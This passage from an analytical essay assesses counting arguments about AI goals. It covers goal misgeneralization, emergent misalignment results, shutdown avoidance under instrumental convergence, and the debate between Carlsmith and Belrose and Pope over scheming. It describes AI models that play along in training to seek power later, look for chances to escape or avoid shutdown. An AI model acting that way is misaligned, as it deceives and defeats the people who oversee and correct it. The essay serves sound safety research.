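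Abdel Sadek and colleagues also analyse training that seeks out levels where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible. An agent that ignored the coin would keep being given levels where the coin is elsewhere. If the method works perfectly and the rewards in those levels are correct, every agent it accepts does nearly as well as possible on the intended goal, whatever mix of levels it meets later. In their experiments, agents trained with existing versions of the method pursued the wrong goal less often than agents given standard training, though some still did. Designers can therefore shift the distribution of goals on purpose, and no argument from the size of a goal space accounts for this.

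### What repeated training runs produce

To measure a training-induced distribution, researchers have to repeat the same training with many different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and other chance details, and record what each agent pursues. Few studies do this, and those with many runs use small models.

The most direct measurement comes from *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for which Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 maze agents. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and then gave each a choice between a yellow gem and a red line in 1,000 new mazes. Most strongly preferred the gem, as if they had learned to seek the colour. But when the line was green instead of red, many preferred the line, while others still chose the gem.

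The explanation is that each image reached the agents as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow shows up in both red and green. An agent could learn to find the yellow line through either channel, and would later favour a red or green line depending on which channel it had relied on. When plain black backgrounds replaced the textured ones, a new set of 100 agents split roughly evenly between red and green lines, although many had no strong preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the earlier imbalance came from the textured backgrounds, whose colours were unevenly spread across the channels.

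They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and some behaved unlike any of the others. One agent, for example, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Rare goals like this are easy to miss. If training produces a goal in one of every 500 runs on average, the chance of missing it is 99.6% with two runs and still 37% with 500.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the training instead of the seed. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then another, and tested each agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects. They then fitted a single score to each object for each agent. These scores predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The agents' choices therefore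 came close to fitting a utility function, even though the agents had never had to choose between most of these objects in training.

The scores were far from symmetric. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents kept valuing features of their first target after training on a second. Agents that valued one object also tended to value similar-looking ones, contrary to the assumption that utilities are independent. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of targets, so their results show how goals vary with training history but not how much they vary by chance between agents with the same history.

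Luck can matter a great deal in language-like models too. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small networks, differing only in their seeds, on statements about the geography of 5,175 cities. They then trained each network to calculate angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on angles that mixed the two groups. All the networks had finished the first stage with errors within a 5% band, but their accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 scored at least 30%. The experiment tested skill and gives no direct evidence about goals, but it shows that networks with similar training error can generalize very differently.

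For large language models, the closest evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) covers 12 open models, with two seeds for all but one. Two models became misaligned under both seeds, three under only one, and the other seven showed no such effect. The three mixed results partly reflect statistical thresholds, since all three models scored worse after training on insecure code under both seeds. Two runs per model are too few to estimate what share of runs go wrong, though they can show that the seed might matter.

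Other work on emergent misalignment examines why training produces the broad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned overall with similar or lower training error. These findings suggest that training favours some generalizations for reasons resembling simplicity. But the experts surveyed before the emergent misalignment results came out failed to predict them, so they evidently couldn't use a general preference for simplicity to work out which solution would count as simple.

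The results can also depend on details that have nothing to do with values. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. To estimate the distribution of goals, researchers would therefore have to vary such details as well as the seed.

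### Which earlier results carry over

Results based on dominance carry over to measures based on simplicity or training, because they hold for every goal in the class they cover.

A simplicity prior even satisfies the full-support condition in Tarsney's Proposition 1, because every region of the goal space with positive volume contains goals whose utilities are all fractions, and a program can compute those. So if a strong position offers every lottery that a weak one does and an extra one, and agents break ties at random, more than half of agents choose the strong position. The majority may be slight, because indifferent goals are so simple that the prior gives them a lot of weight. A training process may never produce the goals that favour the extra lottery, in which case we can say only that agents are at least as likely to choose the strong position as the weak one.

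Permutation arguments apply to trained agents only where training treats outcomes alike. Suppose we swap two outcomes throughout training, including in the inputs, rewards and starting parameters, and everything that could affect the result keeps the same distribution. Training then produces the same distribution of agents, so swapping the two outcomes' utilities doesn't change the measure over goals. The maze agents' training came close to this symmetry. On a black background, swapping the red and green channels leaves a yellow line unchanged, and the agents split about evenly between red and green. The textured backgrounds broke the symmetry, and the agents' preferences became lopsided.

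Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability results don't fill this gap, because they describe what happens as designers change the rewards, not what happens over many training runs with the same rewards, which is what a training-induced measure describes. For example, if a designer rewards agents for finding a key, every run trains them to find a key, even though the designer could have rewarded finding a sword.

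A measured distribution of goals would let us predict the agents that one process produces, but it would give only limited support to instrumental convergence. Tarsney says the same of any result that relies on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals.

Training is especially unlikely to treat shutdown like other outcomes. Developers may reward an agent for stopping when they tell it to, or for finishing tasks that it can't finish once it is off. In either case, swapping shutdown with another outcome would change the training, so neither the 2/3 from the candy problem nor the n/(n + 1) from Krakovna and Kramar's theorem applies. The share of trained agents that avoid shutdown could be higher or lower, and measuring it would take many training runs followed by tests in which the agents really can avoid being switched off.

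## Testing the claim that aligned goals are rare

Developers also treat outcomes that are good for people differently from other outcomes, since they try to train AIs to bring them about. But people who argue that aligned goals are rare usually start from the space of possible goals and consider training afterwards. They may mean that only one goal matches human values exactly, that only a small region of goals comes close enough, or that few goals have a best outcome we could accept. These three claims need different proofs and hold under different measures.

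### An exact match

Suppose human values were one particular utility function, H. Any measure that doesn't concentrate probability on individual goals gives H probability zero. Changing the unit or zero point of H wouldn't affect an agent's choices, so those versions should count as matches too. Together they form a half-plane, which has zero volume if there are at least three outcomes. Every measure with a density therefore gives an exact match probability zero, whatever the coordinates.

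This result is as robust as the one about exact ties, but it is equally true of every other goal. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible also has probability zero, and so does any particular murderous goal. H's zero probability therefore can't show that a harmful goal is more likely than H. A simplicity prior does give individual goals positive probability, but then the odds between H and the paperclip goal depend on the choice of machine.

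An inexact match may also do no harm. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope discuss an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Natural selection can't distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at small black dots, as long as nearly all the dots around it are flies. Infinitely many other targets would fit the frog's history equally well, and the frog would still eat with any of them. Belrose and Pope conclude that selection and training only have to produce the right behaviour in situations the system is likely to meet. This is less reassuring for an AI than for a frog that stays in its pond, because an AI that gains new abilities meets situations unlike those in its training.

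### A near miss

The claim about near misses often starts from a list of features that an AI's values must all get right, such as concern about pain, freedom and future people. Suppose there are ten features, and each is right with probability 0.1. If they are independent, the probability that all ten are right is one in ten billion.

But the features may have a common cause. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that training makes an AI care about whatever people care about, which sets all ten features right at once. The chance that all ten are right is then at least 1/2. This increase isn't due to correlation alone, because the common cause also raises each feature's own chance of being right from 0.1 to at least 1/2. If we keep each chance at 0.1, the chance that all ten are right can be anything from 0 (if exactly one feature is right each time) to 0.1 (if they are always all right or all wrong).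 Correlation alone can therefore raise the original figure of 0.1^10 by a factor of a billion.

If a measure is permutation-invariant, we can limit the probability of goals close to H without assuming that utilities are independent. Suppose there are ten outcomes, H spaces their utilities evenly from 0 to 1, and a goal is close to H if it puts every outcome's utility within 0.05 of H's value. We can rearrange H's utilities among the outcomes in 3,628,800 ways, and each arrangement has its own region of close goals. These regions don't overlap, and the measure gives them all the same probability. The region around H therefore has a probability of at most about 1 in 3.6 million, even if the utilities are highly correlated.

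The limit is much weaker if human values are less demanding. If H gives one catastrophe 0 and the other nine outcomes 1, there are only ten arrangements, and the region around H can have a share of up to 1/10. In both cases, the same limit applies to the region around each rearranged goal. When the utilities are evenly spaced, for example, goals close to H are exactly as common as goals close to the reverse of H.

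Permutation invariance also rules out the common cause by assumption, because a process that aims at H makes H more likely than its rearrangements. If we require only full support, the region's share can be any value strictly between 0 and 1, by the earlier proof about densities.

Closeness in utility is also a poor guide to what an agent will do. An agent that can bring about any outcome would choose H's worst one if its goal put that outcome at the top, even if the goal matched H on nine others. The agent would still do what we want if its goal kept H's best outcome at the top and scrambled the rest.

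### An acceptable best outcome

We can avoid measuring closeness by asking whether a goal's best outcome is one we could accept. If an agent can choose among N outcomes, each outcome is best for 1/N of goals under every permutation-invariant measure without ties, as in the candy problem. So if A of the outcomes are acceptable, A/N of goals have an acceptable best outcome.

As with the candy wrappers, the share depends on how we list the outcomes. The table starts with ten outcomes, two of them acceptable, and then splits some of the ten into versions the agent can choose between.

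| How we list the outcomes | Acceptable | Total | Share of goals with an acceptable best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| 12 versions of each acceptable outcome | 24 | 32 | 75% |
| 100 versions of each unacceptable outcome | 2 | 802 | 0.25% |
| 12 versions of every outcome | 24 | 120 | 20% |

People who think aligned goals are extremely rare often have something like the third row in mind, since almost every arrangement of the world's atoms contains no living people. But a goal that gives independent utilities to arrangements of atoms is strange, because the agent would want every atom in one exact place. Using the same list also weakens the case for instrumental convergence because, as Ofer showed, an agent locked in a box then has as many possible futures as one outside it.

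The share also depends on what the agent can do. If a weak agent can reach only ten outcomes and nine are acceptable, 90% of goals are safe for it. More power lowers that share if most of the outcomes it adds are bad. If the agent has to choose between gambles, the share depends on the spacing of its utilities too, as it did in the choice between candy and a coin flip.

The proof of A/N has the same form as the proof that most goals favour survival. Suppose one of the ten original outcomes is shutdown. Then 90% of goals rank something above shutdown, just as 80% have an unacceptable best outcome. Anyone who accepts one proof and rejects the other needs a reason to treat the cases differently.

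Someone could accept that most goals favour survival without accepting that few have an acceptable best outcome. One possible reason is that shutdown may be a single outcome from the agent's point of view, whereas good futures can differ from one another in as many ways as bad ones. The fact that developers train AIs to prefer good outcomes is a weaker reason to reject only the claim about aligned goals, because training AIs to accept shutdown undermines the survival result in the same way.

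### Which measures are reasonable

The boldest defence of the rarity claim is the comment, quoted earlier, that AI seems to care about the wrong things under every measure that seems reasonable. The commenter was answering a critic who had asked what counting contributes. The critic pointed out that you can infer that your lottery ticket will probably lose from the fact that most tickets lose, but only because every ticket has the same chance.

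The critic's biased coin shows that when possibilities aren't equally likely, a few of them can have most of the probability. Suppose we start with 101 equally likely guesses about the coin's chance of heads, one for each whole percentage from 0% to 100%. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, the seven guesses from 57% to 63% have more than 95% of the probability, although they make up only 7% of the list.

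The defender replied that we can still count if we multiply each number by the relevant probability. That is true, but the result then depends mostly on those probabilities, and a long list of bad goals proves little without them. The defender also claimed that, under any reasonable model of what neural networks tend to learn, the solutions that fit the training data but generalize badly vastly outweigh the ones that generalize as intended.

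The critic asked why this wouldn't also rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis, and assistants that follow instructions in other languages after tuning on English examples. The critic also cited CoinRun, where moving the coin in a small share of levels largely fixed the agents' behaviour. These are good counterexamples to the idea that training hardly ever produces what people want, but they don't show that an AI would share human values in general, since a network can label pictures correctly without valuing anything.

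Neither side listed the measures it considered reasonable, so nobody could check the claim that aligned goals are rare. If the outcomes are fixed and few are acceptable, the claim is true for every permutation-invariant measure without ties, because the share of aligned goals is A/N, the number of acceptable outcomes divided by the total number of outcomes. Nobody has proved it for the distributions that training procedures induce.

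Another commenter tried to explain what counting adds when simple goals get more weight. "The goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on make a much longer list than "the goal is helpfulness". "The goal is" is also a shorter instruction than "the goal is helpfulness", and random bits can fill the blank. If helpfulness takes 20 bits to specify, random bits will produce it about once in a million tries. Counting and simplicity agree in this example, but it assumes that an AI has a separate slot for its goal and that chance fills it. Training may not create such a slot or fill it at random.

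### Counting sample spaces

In the 2026 exchange about Bertrand's paradox, a commenter said that friendly minds make up a large share of the possibilities in almost no sample space. The critic called this a counting argument about counting arguments.

Such a count needs a measure over sample spaces, because measures can be paired up. If a measure gives friendly goals a share p, strictly between 0 and 1, we can multiply its density by (1 − p)/p on the friendly goals and by p/(1 − p) on the rest. The new measure gives friendly goals a share of 1 − p, and repeating the step with the new share restores the original. Every measure that makes friendly goals rare therefore has its own partner that makes them common, so a count alone can't show that one kind outnumbers the other.

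The commenter had a better argument than the count: making friendly AIs likely would require adding a lot of ad hoc, very specific information to the distribution. The commenter imagined a language model with a quadrillion layers and every possible setting of its parameters. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly. The argument amounts to a simplicity prior over measures, which gives less weight to measures that take longer to describe.

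The critic replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps almost none would produce legs, since most of the creatures would be blobs of brain. Yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. A description of that process needn't mention legs, so a simple process can make a rare property common. This answers the point about ad hoc information well. But as the critic admitted, we don't know how hard it is to set up a process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill us.

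The commenter also illustrated the view with made-up numbers. A random superintelligent network might have a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly. That chance might rise to about 20% if people built the network from a pretrained model, and to about 50% after further training. The final figure depends almost entirely on beliefs about training, so someone who started from 1 in 10^99 and had the same beliefs about trained models would also end up at 50%.

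### Carlsmith's counting argument for scheming

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith considers only models that would get high reward in training, and compares several kinds. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects during each episode, the stretch of activity that developers grade. A model could do well because it wants those coins, because it wants something that nearly always comes with them, or because it wants the reward itself. Each of these requires a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer could have many different goals, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time.

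Carlsmith acknowledges that an infinite space of goals seems to need a measure and that he uses "count" loosely. He adds that a real computer allows only finitely many parameter settings, so one could literally count them. He also doesn't endorse moving directly from "more schemers" to "training will probably produce a schemer", since that seems to assume training is equally likely to select any model that scores well.

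He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants in the area for every Mexican one, but Bob may prefer Mexican food. If we don't know his preference, we might be inclined to spread our probability over cuisines instead of restaurants. Chinese and Mexican food would then be equally likely, whereas counting restaurants makes Chinese food ten times as likely.

This is why he prefers the looser, "hazy" version, though the number of goals still matters to him. A model could also play along in training because it wants its developers to get raises, but he wouldn't give that possibility much weight without further reasons, since the goal is so unusual.

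Carlsmith's other caveat is that training can select for rare goals, just as people build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of training could at least halve the number of goals that remain, 100 steps would be enough to overcome those odds, and a very large training run may have more than a million. If each step contributed only a hundredth as much, training would still need only 10,000 steps.

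Those steps help only if they favour honest models over schemers. If a schemer and an honest model behave identically, rewarding their behaviour a million times doesn't favour either one. Carlsmith hopes schemers will do slightly worse because they have to do extra reasoning, such as checking for chances to escape. Developers might increase that disadvantage by putting models under time pressure or making real opportunities hard to distinguish from traps.

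Carlsmith, in *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)*, says that most of the other arguments for scheming also rely on counting. One is that training might by chance give the model an ambitious long-term goal before it understands its situation. Another is that, once the model understands its situation, some schemer-like goal will probably be close to whatever goal it already has. Both seem more likely if schemer-like goals are common. If we reject the counting argument, these arguments lose some of their force, though they also depend on claims about the path that training takes.

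Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a model performs well in training in substantial part to gain power later. The estimate is for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has had ordinary training on varied, long-horizon tasks. He says the number comes from his gut. He finds scheming "scarily common in goal-space" but also thinks it explains a real model's good behaviour only if several separate things are true.

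One of these is that the model has a coherent goal. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) likewise begins its outline of the usual argument with the claim that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed. If many systems are not goal-directed, we can't infer what share of systems is dangerous from a share of goals.

### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope object that an argument with the same structure gives a false prediction about ordinary neural networks. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits, meaning that it does well only on its training examples, can do almost anything on other inputs. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect training to produce one.

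They calculate the odds for a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. The training set had 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions get all of those right. A function picked at random from these has roughly a 1 in 10^185,000,000 chance of getting more than half of the remaining problems right, yet real networks do learn to add.

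To rule out the possibility that networks can't represent the bad functions, Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training found a network that was 98.5% accurate on new examples, even though many of the bad networks were close to it in parameter space.

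Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, draws a similar parallel with creationism. Creationists count the possible sequences of a protein, point out that hardly any of them work, and conclude that working proteins couldn't have arisen by chance. A chain of 100 amino acids, each of one of 20 kinds, has about 10^130 possible sequences, but evolution doesn't pick one at random. The comparison is fair to arguments that ignore training but less fair to Carlsmith's, since he counts only models that already score well in training.

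Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parallel with overfitting shows that we can't infer what training will produce from the number of functions. But it can't support a figure as low as 0.1% by itself, because it removes a reason to expect schemers without giving a reason to expect honest models. They offer other evidence for expecting honest models, such as networks' tendency to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it sees an opportunity.

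### Replies to the parallel

Carlsmith replied that an argument can be reasonable even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, it seems sensible to give a high probability to Bob having Chinese food for dinner. We then learn that Bob played golf last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Carlsmith doesn't think this should change our guess about dinner much. Similarly, he thinks it might have been reasonable to give real weight to overfitting before anyone had seen the results.

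The reply works only if overfitting and scheming are unrelated. Belrose and Pope think both are questions about how networks generalize, in which case success with one is evidence about the other. Carlsmith accepts that this could be a good argument if someone identified what training favours and showed that schemers lack it. A bias toward consistent behaviour may not be enough, because a schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards. A bias toward simplicity might even favour schemers, if their goals are simpler.

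He also asked what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems natural to give each of them a probability of about 1/1,000, even though nobody designed the town to work like a die. This is a fair challenge to anyone who rejects the principle completely. But the murder case starts with an obvious list of suspects, and we have no such list when counting schemers.

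Other commenters said that Belrose and Pope had attacked a cruder argument than the hazy version Carlsmith believes. Belrose and Pope answered that the hazy version still spreads probability roughly evenly over an ill-defined set of "ways" to end up with a schemer, and that its vagueness is another reason to doubt it. That seems right if the hazy version is meant to produce a number like 25%, but it needs much weaker assumptions if it is only a reason not to dismiss scheming.

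Belrose and Pope also say that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize the way people want. One commenter objected that people have become fairly good at predicting what networks will learn. When a network generalizes badly, its developers work out what was missing from the data, collect more and try again. The successes we see are partly the result of this process. It works well when developers can see the mistake, but a schemer would hide it.

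The commenter who gave the aardvark example also argued that the good behaviour of CoinRun agents is weak evidence about AIs capable of scheming. If an AI can scheme, almost any long-term goal fits its training perfectly, because giving the right answers is the best way to pursue that goal. CoinRun agents couldn't reason like that. The commenter accepted that counting is negligible evidence of danger if we have other reasons to think that scheming isn't a realistic possibility.

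### Whether any version needs no measure

Some related claims hold without a measure over goals, but they aren't claims about rarity. For example, if even one possible schemer would do as well in training as an honest model, then a perfect training score doesn't guarantee an honest model. We can't infer from this how often training would produce such a schemer.

A stronger result compares the two models directly. If they always behave identically in training, updating only on that behaviour leaves the odds between them unchanged. This holds under every measure that gives both models positive probability. More of the same training data therefore won't help us tell them apart, but a person who starts out confident that the model is honest will stay confident.

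We might also try to do without a majority, since an unlikely risk can still matter. Suppose a precaution uses one unit of resources and would prevent a loss of 10,000 units if the AI turned out to be a schemer. It is worth taking if the chance of a schemer is above 0.01%. Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1% and Carlsmith's of 25% are both above that, so all three could agree to take the precaution even though their estimates differ by a factor of 250. But this argument still requires a lower limit on the chance, and the family of full-support measures doesn't provide one. Someone who puts the chance at one in a trillion still gives schemers a nonzero probability, but would skip the precaution.
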